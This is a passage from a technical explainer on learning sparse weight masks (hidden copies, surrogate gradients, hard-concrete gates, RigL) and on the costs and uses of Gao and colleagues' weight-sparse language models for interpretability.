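| 1 | (1, −0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (1, −0.5, 0, 0) | 0.325 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5, 0.6, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0.6, 0) | 0.150 |
| 3 | (1, −0.625, 0.65, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0.65, 0) | 0.141 |
| 4 | (1, −0.75, 0.688, 0.1) | (1, −0.75, 0, 0) | 0.356 |
| 5 | (1, −0.688, 0.888, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0.888, 0) | 0.134 |

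The third weight now builds up over two steps and displaces the second, which more than halves the loss. But while the second weight is off, the network behaves as if it were zero, so the gradient keeps pushing its hidden value past the ideal of −0.5. At step 4, its magnitude is large enough to displace the third weight, and the loss jumps above its starting value.

Jayakumar and colleagues suspected that something like this slows learning at high sparsity, when weights on either side of the cutoff are close in size. They added a penalty that shrinks the weights in $B$, and made it stronger for those the network isn't using. The penalty also makes it easier for weights outside $B$ to enter it, because they keep their size while the weights in $B$ shrink. In ordinary training the learning rate also falls over time, which slows the swapping.

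In a test on a language model with 285 million weights, the dense version reached a perplexity of 18.3. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. A version using 57 million weights reached 19.8 when training updated the whole hidden copy, and 21.3 when it updated only 40 per cent of it. A smaller dense model with 94 million weights reached 21.5. Updating only part of the copy was meant to reduce the resources needed for training, so someone interested only in readability might well choose to update it all.

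### A step forward and a slope backward

Another approach keeps the score for each connection and uses a false gradient to train it. In the forward pass the mask is a true step function, so each connection is fully on or off. In the backward pass, the procedure pretends that the step was a smooth curve. If $v=mw$ is the weight in use and each open connection costs $\lambda$, the update for the score is

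$$s\leftarrow s-\eta\,\sigma'(s)\left(w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}+\lambda\right),$$

where $\sigma'(s)=\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$, the slope of the sigmoid, replaces the zero slope of the step. Gao and colleagues use this kind of gradient for the masks that isolate circuits in a trained model.

Researchers often call the method a straight-through estimator, but they use the name loosely. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes a crude version, which sets the slope to 1 everywhere, from one derived for neurons that fire at random. The crude version is a special case of a surrogate gradient, which is a smooth replacement slope.

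To run the same example through this method, suppose the four weights have already reached their ideal values and stay fixed, so that training adjusts only the scores. Let each open connection cost 0.2. Opening the first connection lowers the loss by 0.5, the second by 0.125, the third by 0.32 and the fourth by 0.005, so the first and third are worth their price and the others aren't. With a learning rate of 1 and a slope of about 0.25, which is the sigmoid's slope near zero, the scores change as follows:

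| Step | Scores | Open connections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.12, 0.12, −0.10, −0.10) | 1 and 2 |
| 1 | (0.07, 0.07, 0.01, −0.15) | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | (0.02, 0.02, −0.04, −0.20) | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | (−0.03, −0.03, 0.07, −0.24) | 3 |
| 4 | (0.17, −0.02, 0.02, −0.29) | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | (0.12, −0.01, −0.03, −0.34) | 1 |

The best mask appears at step 4 but has changed by step 5. When the third connection is closed, the false gradient implies that opening it will reduce the error by 0.64, twice the true amount. Once the connection is open and its weight is ideal, the gradient implies that closing it will not increase the error. The connection's score therefore rises whenever it is closed and falls whenever it is open. Over many steps, the first connection would be open about 80 per cent of the time, the third 69 per cent, the second 20 per cent and the fourth never. This ranking is correct, but the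 mask at any given step may be wrong. Lowering the learning rate makes the swings smaller but does not determine whether the score ends above or below zero.

The choice of slope can make a large difference to accuracy. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) studied physical neurons that fire at random. With a slope of 1 in the hidden layer, test accuracy levelled off below about 93 per cent. A different estimator in that layer raised it above 98 per cent, even with a straight-through estimator in the output layer. These experiments trained neurons rather than weight masks, but they show that a false gradient can limit what a network learns.

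### Gates that are sometimes exactly zero

Louizos and colleagues wanted a true gradient and exact zeros in the same method. They multiply each weight by a random gate $z$ that can be 0, 1 or anything in between. For every batch of training data, the procedure draws a number $u$ evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln u-\ln(1-u)+\ln\alpha}{\beta}\right),\qquad z=\min\bigl(1,\max(0,\;s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\bigr).$$

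Training adjusts $\ln\alpha$ (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the masked weights in *Top-KAST*), and a higher value makes the gate more likely to be open. The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the values cluster near 0 and 1. The limits $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ stretch $s$ slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, and the last step sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the gate can be exactly 0 or 1. The resulting distribution is called the hard concrete.

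Louizos and colleagues set $\beta=2/3$, $\gamma=-0.1$ and $\zeta=1.1$. If $\ln\alpha=0$ and the draw is $u=0.5$, then $s=0.5$ and the gate is half open. A draw of 0.9 gives $s=0.964$, which stretches to 1.057, so the gate is fully open. A draw of 0.1 gives $s=0.036$, which stretches to −0.057, so the gate is shut. For any draw that leaves the gate partly open, a small change in $\ln\alpha$ changes the gate slightly, so the loss has a usable gradient.

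The number of nonzero weights, L0, still can't have a gradient, but its expected value can. The training objective adds up the probability that each gate is open and charges for the total:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\sum_j P(z_j\neq0),\qquad P(z_j\neq0)=\sigma\!\left(\ln\alpha_j-\beta\ln\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

With these settings, $\ln(0.1/1.1)=-2.398$, and two thirds of that is −1.599. A gate with $\ln\alpha=0$ is therefore open with probability $\sigma(1.599)=0.83$, and one with $\ln\alpha=-3$ with probability $\sigma(-1.401)=0.20$. Unlike a penalty on the size of the weights, this penalty doesn't shrink the remaining weights, because it is the same for large and small weights.

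After training, the procedure stops drawing random numbers and sets each gate to $\sigma(\ln\alpha)(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma$, cut off at 0 and 1. This gives 0.5 for $\ln\alpha=0$ and exactly 0 for $\ln\alpha=-3$. The expected number of open gates during training can therefore differ from the final number. For example, a thousand gates with $\ln\alpha=-3$ have an expected count of 198 during training, but all of them are shut in the finished network.

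Gao and colleagues compared these gates with keeping only the largest weights, in a small language-modelling test. They had to start some gates open and others shut, instead of giving them all nearly the same setting. They also had to stop penalising open gates once the network was sparse enough, because strong penalties often shut every gate and ended learning. Even with these changes, the gates gave a slightly higher loss than keeping the largest weights at every level of sparsity. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) had also applied the gates to individual weights. According to Evci and colleagues, whose own method comes next, it found that gates and simply removing small weights gave about the same accuracy for a given sparsity. The more complex mathematics of gates therefore seems to add little accuracy when the only goal is to have few weights.

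### Dropping connections and growing new ones

A network can also start sparse and replace some of its connections at intervals during training. *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity* (Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues, 2017) describes Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET), which starts with randomly placed connections. After each pass through the training data, SET removes a fixed fraction of the connections, those with weights closest to zero. The fraction was 30 per cent in the paper's experiments. SET then adds the same number of connections in new random places, so the total stays constant.

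On handwritten digits, SET gave many connections to inputs in the centre of the picture, where the digits appear, and few or none to those at the edges. A person can see from such a mask alone which parts of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses them.

Random growth wastes many attempts on useless connections. Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, choose new connections by gradient instead. Their method, RigL, repeats the following steps for each layer, usually every 100 training steps:

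1. Drop the connections with the smallest weights.
2. Compute the gradient for all positions, including those without a connection.
3. Add the same number of connections where the gradient is largest, each with a weight of zero.

The fraction $f$ of connections exchanged falls smoothly as training goes on:

$$f(t)=\frac{0.3}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T_{\text{end}}}\right).$$

It starts at 30 per cent, falls to 15 per cent halfway to $T_{\text{end}}$, and reaches zero at $T_{\text{end}}$, about three quarters of the way through training. The remaining steps adjust the weights under a fixed mask.

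In the four-weight example, RigL would drop the second weight, the smaller of the two in use. The gradient for the third position has size 0.8, against 0.1 for the fourth, so RigL adds the new connection at the third, whereas SET might have picked the fourth. The loss rises to 0.45 when the second weight is removed, then falls to 0.31 after one training step and eventually to 0.13. RigL can move away from the mask where the zeroing method gets stuck because it doesn't require a new connection to be larger than an old one.

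However, another exchange would undo the improvement. RigL would have to drop one of two useful weights, and it would choose the third weight, since 0.8 is less than 1. It would then bring back the second weight, where the gradient is now largest. A real layer usually has many weights near zero that RigL can drop more safely, but the example shows why the exchanges have to become rarer and eventually stop.

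Evci and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The dense network classified 76.8 per cent correctly. With 90 per cent of the weights at zero, a random mask that never changed reached 65.8 per cent, SET reached 69.6 and RigL reached 72.0. Training RigL for five times as long raised its accuracy to 75.7 per cent and still took about half the arithmetic of training the dense network once. But in a character-level language model, RigL did worse than gradually removing weights from a dense network.

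"Rigging the Lottery" also tested why fixed masks do so badly. It looked for a path of gradually changing weights from a network trained under a fixed random mask to a better sparse network. Every path it tried using only the connections in those two networks crossed a region of high loss. When all connections were allowed, it found a path along which the loss fell almost steadily. Training the worse network further with RigL, which changes the mask during training, also improved it, while more training under the fixed mask did not. Connections that are not needed in the final network may therefore still help training reach it.

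More recent methods can also use the pattern of existing connections, rather than gradients, to choose new ones. Tyagi and colleagues include two of these methods, CHT and CHTs, in their comparison of image classifiers. At 60 per cent sparsity, both were more accurate than the dense model, by 1.3 and 1.4 percentage points, so the loss of accuracy at moderate sparsity has largely disappeared for this kind of network.

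### What the designer controls

The methods differ in how they set the number of connections and in what they remember about those that are switched off.

| Method | Number of connections | What remains of a connection that is off |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing all but the largest (Gao and colleagues) | Exact | Only the optimiser's running averages |
| Hidden copy (Jayakumar and colleagues) | Exact | Its hidden weight |
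| Step with a surrogate slope | Depends on the price $\lambda$ | Its weight and score |
| Hard-concrete gate (Louizos and colleagues) | Depends on $\lambda$, which charges for the expected number | Its weight and $\ln\alpha$ |
| SET and RigL | Exact | Nothing |

Fixing exactly how many weights a network keeps is convenient for interpretability research, because it lets an experimenter compare two networks with the same number of weights. With a penalty on the number of weights, the experimenter has to adjust $\lambda$ until the counts match, but the data can determine how many connections are worth keeping.

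A designer who chooses an exact number of nonzero weights must also decide whether to set it for each matrix or for the whole network. Gao and colleagues give every matrix the same fraction of nonzero weights. Setting one total for the whole network would let training put connections where they help most, but Jayakumar and colleagues warn that this can remove entire layers, because weights in different layers have different scales. If one matrix's weights are a tenth the size of another's, a common cutoff may delete all of them. As a compromise, Evci and colleagues set each layer's number in advance but keep a larger fraction of the weights in small layers. At 90 per cent sparsity, this raised RigL's accuracy from 72.0 to 73.0 per cent but more than doubled the arithmetic needed to run the network.

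The mask may apply to single weights or to groups of weights. Louizos and colleagues gave all the weights of a neuron one shared gate, so closing the gate removes the neuron. On handwritten digits, this reduced a network from 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons to 219 inputs and hidden layers of 214 and 100. The smaller network had an error rate of 1.4 per cent. A reader has fewer neurons to study, but each neuron in the first hidden layer is still connected to all 219 remaining inputs. Masking single weights can instead leave every neuron in place with only a few connections each.

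Groups can also follow a pattern that suits the hardware, such as at most two nonzero weights in every four. For the language model GPT-2 Medium, Tyagi and colleagues found that the best patterned method had a perplexity 3.75 per cent higher than RigL, which can put its connections anywhere. Learning the order of the inputs reduced the gap to 2.63 per cent. Patterns sometimes arise by accident. Gao and colleagues tried a faster, approximate way of finding the largest weights, which first divided them into groups. The groups lined up with the rows of the matrix and so imposed a structure on the weights, and training got worse.

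Finally, a network can be sparse from the start or become sparse gradually. SET and RigL start at the final sparsity, which saves compute throughout training. Gao and colleagues start with a dense network and remove weights over a large part of training, and find that this helps substantially, probably because useful weights have time to grow before the cutoff becomes strict. Early training then takes as much compute as training a dense network, but this matters less when the goal is a readable model than when it is to save compute.

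### How mask learning fails

A neuron is dead if its output is zero for every input. If all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero and it has no bias, none of those weights receives a gradient. This is because the gradient for an incoming weight depends on the outgoing weights, and the gradient for an outgoing weight depends on the neuron's activation. According to Bengio and colleagues, the problem is worse for neurons that fire only occasionally, because an active neuron has many chances to become inactive, but an inactive one seldom receives the signal that would revive it. To detect dead neurons, one can run the network on a large sample of data and look for neurons whose activation is always zero.

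Gao and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping at least four nonzero weights for each neuron. The rule raises the loss and has no clear effect on interpretability, and many neurons die anyway. They also worry that it keeps irrelevant neurons alive, which could make randomly chosen neurons look less monosemantic. Dead parts aren't always a fault. In the digit network trained with SET, the disconnected inputs at the edges of the picture carried little information.

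A mask can also freeze too early, in which case almost no connections change between two checkpoints while the loss is still far from its best value. Jayakumar and colleagues tested the effect by stopping the updates to unused weights at different points in a 32,000-step run, in an image classifier with 90 per cent of its weights at zero. Accuracy was 68.3 per cent when the updates stopped at the start, 72.1 after 5,000 steps, 74.1 after 16,000 and 74.7 when they never stopped. A mask that settles in the second half of training therefore does little harm. In another run, only about 5 per cent of the weights that were outside $B$ at the start came into use, so the random starting values had already ruled out most of the possible masks.

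One remedy is to choose the extra weights in $B$ at random, so that every weight has a chance of being chosen. This raised accuracy from 73.0 to 74.8 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity, but lowered it from 70.4 to 68.5 per cent at 95 per cent sparsity. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that in a very sparse network, random selection takes too long to find the important weights.

Sudden jumps in the loss are a sign that important connections are switching on and off, as at step 4 of the hidden-copy example, or that the steps are too large. Gao and colleagues found that limiting the size of the gradient was essential, and that raising the learning rate gradually at the start was critical for stability at high learning rates. With the zeroing method, small steps keep the loss stable but make it harder for a zeroed weight to return.

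Gates can also stay partly open after training. With the settings used by Louizos and colleagues, this happens to any gate with $\ln\alpha$ between about −2.4 and 2.4. It does little harm when the gate applies to a single weight, because one can multiply the weight by the gate and keep an ordinary sparse matrix. But a gate of 0.04 still counts as a connection, and anyone interpreting the network has to decide whether to ignore it. One can detect the problem by plotting a histogram of the gates, or by rounding them all to 0 or 1 and checking whether the loss changes a lot.

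Tyagi and colleagues deal with a similar problem when they learn the order of a layer's inputs. They start with a matrix of fractions and add a penalty that is zero only when each row and column contains a single 1. For each row or column, the penalty is the sum of the entries minus the square root of the sum of their squares. The row $(0.5,\,0.5)$ adds 0.29 to the penalty, while $(1,\,0)$ adds nothing. Once a layer's penalty is small enough, they round the matrix entries and freeze the order.

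Scores trained with a surrogate slope produce no partly open gates, so a histogram of the mask would not reveal which connections are still unsettled. These connections keep switching between open and shut, which is visible only over multiple training steps. Anyone who interprets the network from a single checkpoint may therefore mistake a connection for part of the mechanism when it was open only because training stopped at that step.

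## Training a language model with almost all weights at zero, and what it costs

Gao and colleagues make their language models sparse by zeroing all but the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. This is the method that got stuck in the previous section's four-weight example. To get a usable model this way, they also made several changes to the training data, the architecture and the learning rate. Some of these changes make the network easier to interpret, and others keep training stable while the network loses most of its weights.

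### The data and the architecture

The models learn to predict Python code generated by two earlier OpenAI language models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. Ten billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary Python. Gao and colleagues hoped the simple code would make interesting circuits visible in smaller models. They did not train a model without it for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the models' interpretability comes from the simple code.

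The design is close to GPT-2's. Most of the models have 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels, and process up to 256 tokens at a time. If the MLP layers are four times as wide as the residual stream, as in GPT-2, that makes about 410 million weights. The sparsest models keep roughly one weight in a thousand, which would be about 410,000 at this size. The limit on nonzero weights also covers the biases and the embeddings (the matrices that turn tokens into residual channels), so widening the model doesn't have to add any nonzero weights.

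A transformer rescales the channels of the residual stream before each layer reads them. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of all channels. This step turns a stream of $(4,0,0,0)$ into $(3,-1,-1,-1)$, which has no zero channels. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which keeps zero channels at zero because it only divides by the root mean square. It turns the same stream into $(2,0,0,0)$.

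The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations, by absolute value, at each node location, and each attention head has just 16 channels. In some models, each head also has an attention sink, a learned number that lets it put part of its attention on nothing. Without one, a head's attention must add up to 1 over the tokens in the text, even when none of them is relevant.

One part of the model, a bigram table, is fully dense. It has an entry for every pair of tokens, and the model adds the current token's row directly to its output scores. Gao and colleagues include the table because some tokens in Python nearly always follow others, as a full stop follows "self", and a sparse network would otherwise have to use scarce weights to memorize such pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, ten times the number of nonzero weights in the rest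 of a model of this size when one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Despite the table's size, each entry has an obvious meaning, which is how much one token raises or lowers the chance of another coming next.

### What happens at each training step

Each training step first computes the gradient and scales it down if its root mean square exceeds 1. AdamW then updates all the weights, including those currently at zero. Finally, the step keeps the largest weights in each matrix and zeroes the rest, except where this would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights.

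The AdamW settings contain one unusual number. AdamW divides the running average of a weight's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size plus a small constant $\varepsilon$, which normally only prevents division by zero. Gao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, ten million times the common value of $10^{-8}$. Leaving aside the optimiser's steady shrinking of weights, a weight whose gradient stays at $g$ takes steps of size

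$$\eta\,\frac{|g|}{|g|+\varepsilon}.$$

With the common value of $\varepsilon$, gradients of 0.1 and 0.001 both produce steps of almost exactly $\eta$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the steps are $\eta/2$ and about $\eta/100$. This difference probably matters more here than in ordinary training, because a zeroed weight has only one step to grow larger than a surviving one. If all steps were the same size, zeroed weights with weak gradients would be as likely to return as those with strong ones.

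The number of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training, or over the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models. Gao and colleagues found that sparser models need larger learning rates, so they multiply the usual learning-rate schedule by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights at that point. Removing weights gradually did not help without this adjustment.

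*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) describes a smaller replication in which the number of nonzero weights fell exponentially rather than in a straight line, which gave a slightly lower loss. The table below compares the two schedules when one weight in a thousand is nonzero at the end. The third column gives the increase in the learning rate that the square-root rule would produce under the straight-line schedule.

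| Training completed | Weights left, straight line | Learning-rate factor | Weights left, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 25% | 50% | 1.4 | 3.2% |
| 40% | 20% | 2.2 | 0.40% |
| 49% | 2.1% | 6.9 | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 31.6 | 0.10% |

Under the linear schedule, the network loses 95 per cent of its remaining weights at the end of pruning, between 49 and 50 per cent of the way through training, while the learning rate more than quadruples. The exponential schedule removes the same proportion of the remaining weights at every step, so the network reaches high sparsity early and has much longer to adapt to it.

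Gao and colleagues had a bug that made the embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse within a few steps in the middle of training, instead of gradually. They left it in because fixing it made the models very slightly worse in both loss and interpretability.

### Which choices the tests support

Gao and colleagues tested many of these choices by changing one at a time. They ran the experiments at different times with slightly different settings and warn against comparing numbers between plots, so their overall conclusions are more reliable than small differences in loss.

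| Choice | Effect on loss | Effect on interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the gradient | Essential for stable training | – |
| Raising the learning rate gradually at the start | Substantially better | – |
| Removing weights gradually, with the adjusted learning rate | Substantially better | – |
| Dense bigram table | Better | Should free other parts of the model, by argument |
| Attention sinks | Little change | Cleaner attention circuits |
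| Heads of 16 channels | – | Better, but only anecdotally |
| No information about token positions | Roughly neutral | Probably worse |
| At least four weights per neuron | Worse | Unclear |
| Simple Python in the training data | Not tested | Not tested |

The results about loss are better supported than the choices meant to make the model easier to interpret. In some earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues gave the model extra read-only channels that recorded each token's position in the text, and found that this made attention patterns sparser and improved interpretability. Oddly, most of the later models omit these channels. Someone following the recipe to get an interpretable model might do well to include them.

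They are also unsure whether they would keep the four-weight rule in future. When neurons have only a handful of weights each, reserving four for every neuron takes connections from neurons that could use them better, which may explain the higher loss.

### The capability-interpretability frontier

A model can be easy to interpret because it does very little, so Gao and colleagues plot each model's loss against the size of its circuits. The capability-interpretability frontier is the best interpretability obtainable at each level of model performance. They measure circuit size as the geometric mean of the number of edges across 20 simple Python tasks, so that one huge circuit does not dominate the result. The sixteenfold advantage of sparse models over dense ones, mentioned earlier, is based on this measure.

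| Change | Loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same width | Worse | Smaller |
| Greater width, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Generally larger |

Setting more weights to zero makes a model more interpretable but less capable. Widening the model improves both measures. Switching off some activations also improves the tradeoff between them, but switching off too many produces models that are worse than others on both.

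Gao and colleagues explain the benefit of width by the number of bits needed to say which weights are nonzero. Suppose a network has 16 positions and may fill four of them. There are 1,820 ways to do this, so identifying one takes $\log_2 1820\approx10.8$ bits. With 64 positions, the same four weights can go in 635,376 arrangements, which takes 19.3 bits. In general, with $N$ positions and $L_0$ nonzero weights,

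$$\log_2\binom{N}{L_0}\approx L_0\log_2\frac{eN}{L_0}.$$

Specifying the positions of a million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 bits per weight when there are ten million possible positions, 8.1 bits when there are a hundred million, and 11.4 bits when there are a billion. A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights can therefore store more information in their positions, as well as the information in their values. It can also compute anything the narrower network can, by leaving the extra neurons disconnected.

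Circuits can shrink at the same time because the connections are spread over more neurons. Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons, so if the number of nonzero weights is fixed, each neuron has half as many connections on average. A wide model can use separate neurons for two behaviours that a narrow model would have to combine.

The bits measure how many arrangements are possible, but training still has to find a good one. The return on width also diminishes quickly, because each tenfold increase in positions adds only about 3.3 bits per nonzero weight, whether from ten million to a hundred million or from a hundred million to a billion.

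Training on more text, usually the easiest thing to add to a run, doesn't shift the frontier between loss and circuit size. With more tokens the loss improved, but the circuits for the same tasks generally grew. A low loss therefore doesn't indicate a readable model, even among models trained by the same recipe. Someone who wants small circuits may have to stop training while the loss is still improving.

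The direction of the trade-off also depends on how interpretability is measured. Gao and colleagues replaced the activation of every node in a circuit with one of two values, to test whether each node could be described as simply on or off. At a fixed width, this generally harmed circuits less in models with *more* nonzero weights, though the results were very noisy. Some nodes could not be reduced to two values because the strength of their activation carries information. One, for example, takes different values for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. A sparser model may therefore have fewer edges to follow but finer differences in activation to explain along each edge.

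Drori's replication partly confirms the main result in very small models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

### Why the models are so expensive

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Much of that compute goes to multiplying by zeros, which ordinary software handles like any other number. Drori's models show how quickly the number of zeros grows. The last column of the table is calculated from the width and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, the size listed for *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, a public model built with the same procedure.

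| Width | Share of weights nonzero | Nonzero weights | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | all (dense) | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1/64 | 0.5 million | 34 million |
| 3,072 | 1/200 | 1.3 million | 252 million |
| 4,096 | 1/500 | 0.9 million | 436 million |

The widest model has fewer nonzero weights than the dense one but about 300 times as many weight positions, so a program that treats zeros like other numbers does about 300 times as much arithmetic for each token. Drori did not match the models' losses, so this only illustrates how a factor in the hundreds can arise.

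Skipping the zeros is hard on a graphics processor (GPU). Most of its speed comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and the chip loads the matrix from memory for them in rectangular tiles. A tile of 128 by 256 has 32,768 positions. If one in a thousand weights is nonzero and these are scattered at random, the average tile contains about 33 of them. The chance that a tile has no nonzero weights is less than one in a hundred trillion, so the chip can't skip any tiles.

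Instead of its tensor cores, a GPU can use its general-purpose cores, which don't need to process the matrix in tiles. On the H100, a widely used GPU, the tensor cores perform about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Switching can therefore save time only if it removes more than fifteen sixteenths of the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues found the general-purpose cores faster when less than 1 per cent of the weights were nonzero. With one nonzero weight in a thousand, the multiplication would be at most about 60 times faster than a dense one on the tensor cores, and finding the scattered numbers in memory would reduce that gain.

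Another option is to require at least two zeros in every group of four weights, a pattern that the tensor cores support directly. In theory, this can at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues usually got less. The pattern is most useful when between 1 and 50 per cent of the weights are nonzero, and their sparsest models fall well below that range.

Gao and colleagues conclude that networks whose few nonzero weights are scattered can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones, even on chips designed for them. Such a chip would need wiring to bring any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip can fill with more arithmetic units.

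Training also involves computation that sparse weights don't reduce. Each training step computes three matrix products of about the same size for each weight matrix. The forward pass uses one, and another carries the gradient back to earlier layers. Both multiply sparse weights by dense arrays. The third computes the gradient for the weights themselves and multiplies two dense arrays. Even if perfect software reduced the time for the first two to zero, the third would limit the overall speedup to a factor of three. Only the gradients of weights that survive the cutoff matter in the end, but the procedure has to compute all the gradients to find out which weights survive. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating this choice or spreading it over many steps, as RigL does by looking for new connections only at intervals.

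AdamW also keeps two running averages for every position. For a model with 410 million positions, these averages take up about 3.3 gigabytes at four bytes per number, compared with 1.6 megabytes for the 410,000 weights left at the end. Early attempts to keep the averages for only the most important positions made training noticeably worse.

Removing weights gradually also limits how much computation can be saved, because the model starts dense and keeps many nonzero weights for much of training. Under the straight-line schedule, an average of about 25 per cent of the weights are nonzero during training, or 40 per cent when the removal takes up 80 per cent of the run. So even if computation fell in exact proportion to the number of nonzero weights, training would still take at least a quarter of the computation it does now. Drori's exponential schedule would bring the average down to about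 7 per cent. Gao and colleagues also tried removing the weights within the first few steps and still reached a similar final loss, which suggests that this extra computation, at least, is avoidable.

The researchers left most of these savings for later because faster software would have required rebuilding their code in ways that made it harder to try new ideas. The factor of 100 to 1,000 therefore describes a research prototype, and part of it comes from wasted capacity such as dead neurons. Better software and training methods could reduce it considerably, though the hardware argument implies that a large gap would remain.

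### The difficulty of scaling up

Compute is only one of the obstacles to training larger models. Gao and colleagues report that scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while preserving interpretability remains a challenge. They repeat this in the abstract for ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2026.

Widening a sparse model can increase its computation much faster than its number of nonzero weights. Suppose a designer wants ten times as many nonzero weights but no more connections per neuron, since more would make the network harder to follow. With the same number of layers, the model needs ten times as many neurons and residual channels, so its matrices have a hundred times as many positions. Hardware that can't skip zeros must then do a hundred times as much arithmetic per token. Adding layers instead would increase the arithmetic only tenfold,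 but it would also lengthen the paths through the network.

The follow-ups published in 2026 still use small models. Drori's sparse model with the most nonzero weights has 1.3 million of them, in two layers, and was trained on 2 billion tokens. *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625* also has two layers and was trained on 3 billion tokens. Drori's code runs about three times as fast as the code OpenAI released, which is useful but small compared with a factor of 100 or more.

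Leaving part of the network dense might recover some of the lost performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* says that Drori coupled a sparse reasoning core to a dense output head (the matrix that turns the last layer's residual stream into predictions) and got a better trade-off than fully sparse training. Drori's own account mentions no dense head and makes no such comparison, and its weight counts rule out a dense head. In the model of width 1,024, a dense head would have 4,096 × 1,024 weights, or 4.2 million, but Drori lists 0.5 million nonzero weights in total, which is what remains if every matrix, including the head, keeps one weight in 64.

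The description may refer to a dense bigram table, if Drori kept that part of the recipe, or to the dense model that Drori linked to each sparse one during training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* lists only the sparse model's loss for the linked pair, 2.98 nats on its training corpus. A sparse core with a dense head is still a reasonable idea, since the output head is a single matrix with a fairly clear function, but these numbers do not test it.

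Faster software does exist for much larger sparse networks, but for a different kind of sparsity. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) presents GPU programs that exploit scattered zeros in the MLP layers of language models, in both training and use. Their format sends the 99 per cent of tokens that are highly sparse down a fast path and keeps a dense backup for the rest. Sakana AI, which developed the programs with NVIDIA, reports speedups of more than 20 per cent in models with billions of parameters, and larger reductions in memory and energy use. Since the amount of sparsity varies from token to token, the zeros are apparently in the activations, so the weight matrices can still be dense.

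### What the models are for

Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to use their method to train an interpretable frontier model from scratch or to interpret an existing one completely. In a note titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team writes that weight sparsity comes at "a terrible cost". He describes having to train a new model as a downside that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

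The researchers mainly hope to produce a fully interpretable model of moderate size. In a summary of the work, Gao suggests that fully understanding even a model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition. Such models would serve as model organisms, as fruit flies do in genetics. If transformers of all sizes share some circuit patterns, researchers could learn the patterns in a sparse model and then look for them in a frontier model. If the present compute ratio held at that scale, a sparse model with GPT-3's abilities would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train as a dense one.

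The plan depends on sparse and dense models solving problems in similar ways. As preliminary evidence, Gao and colleagues compared the losses of a sparse and a dense model on individual tokens. The losses were about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models that started from different random weights. But any two competent models are likely to have high losses on the same tokens, because some code is harder to predict. The result would be much the same if the models computed their predictions in different ways, so finding shared patterns will require comparing the circuits themselves.

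To use fewer resources, researchers could couple a sparse model to a frontier model and train the sparse model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as those involving deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. This would leave most of the frontier model unexplained, but Gao and colleagues think it could still contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. They also hope sparse circuits will give automated interpretability tools simpler parts to work with, since tracing large circuits by hand would take too long.

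To avoid the inefficiency of sparse training, OpenAI suggests either extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach, partly because sparse training requires additional computation.

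## Extracting and reading a circuit from a sparse model

A model with one nonzero weight in a thousand can still have hundreds of thousands of connections, and only a few of them matter for any one behaviour. To find those few, Gao and colleagues apply a second kind of mask after training. This mask switches off nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and leaves the weights unchanged. They call this pruning, and they use it to isolate a circuit rather than to replace the full model.

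### Searching for the smallest circuit

The procedure gives each node a gate $m_i$, which is 0 or 1, and replaces the node's activation $x_i$ with

$$m_i\,x_i+(1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i,$$

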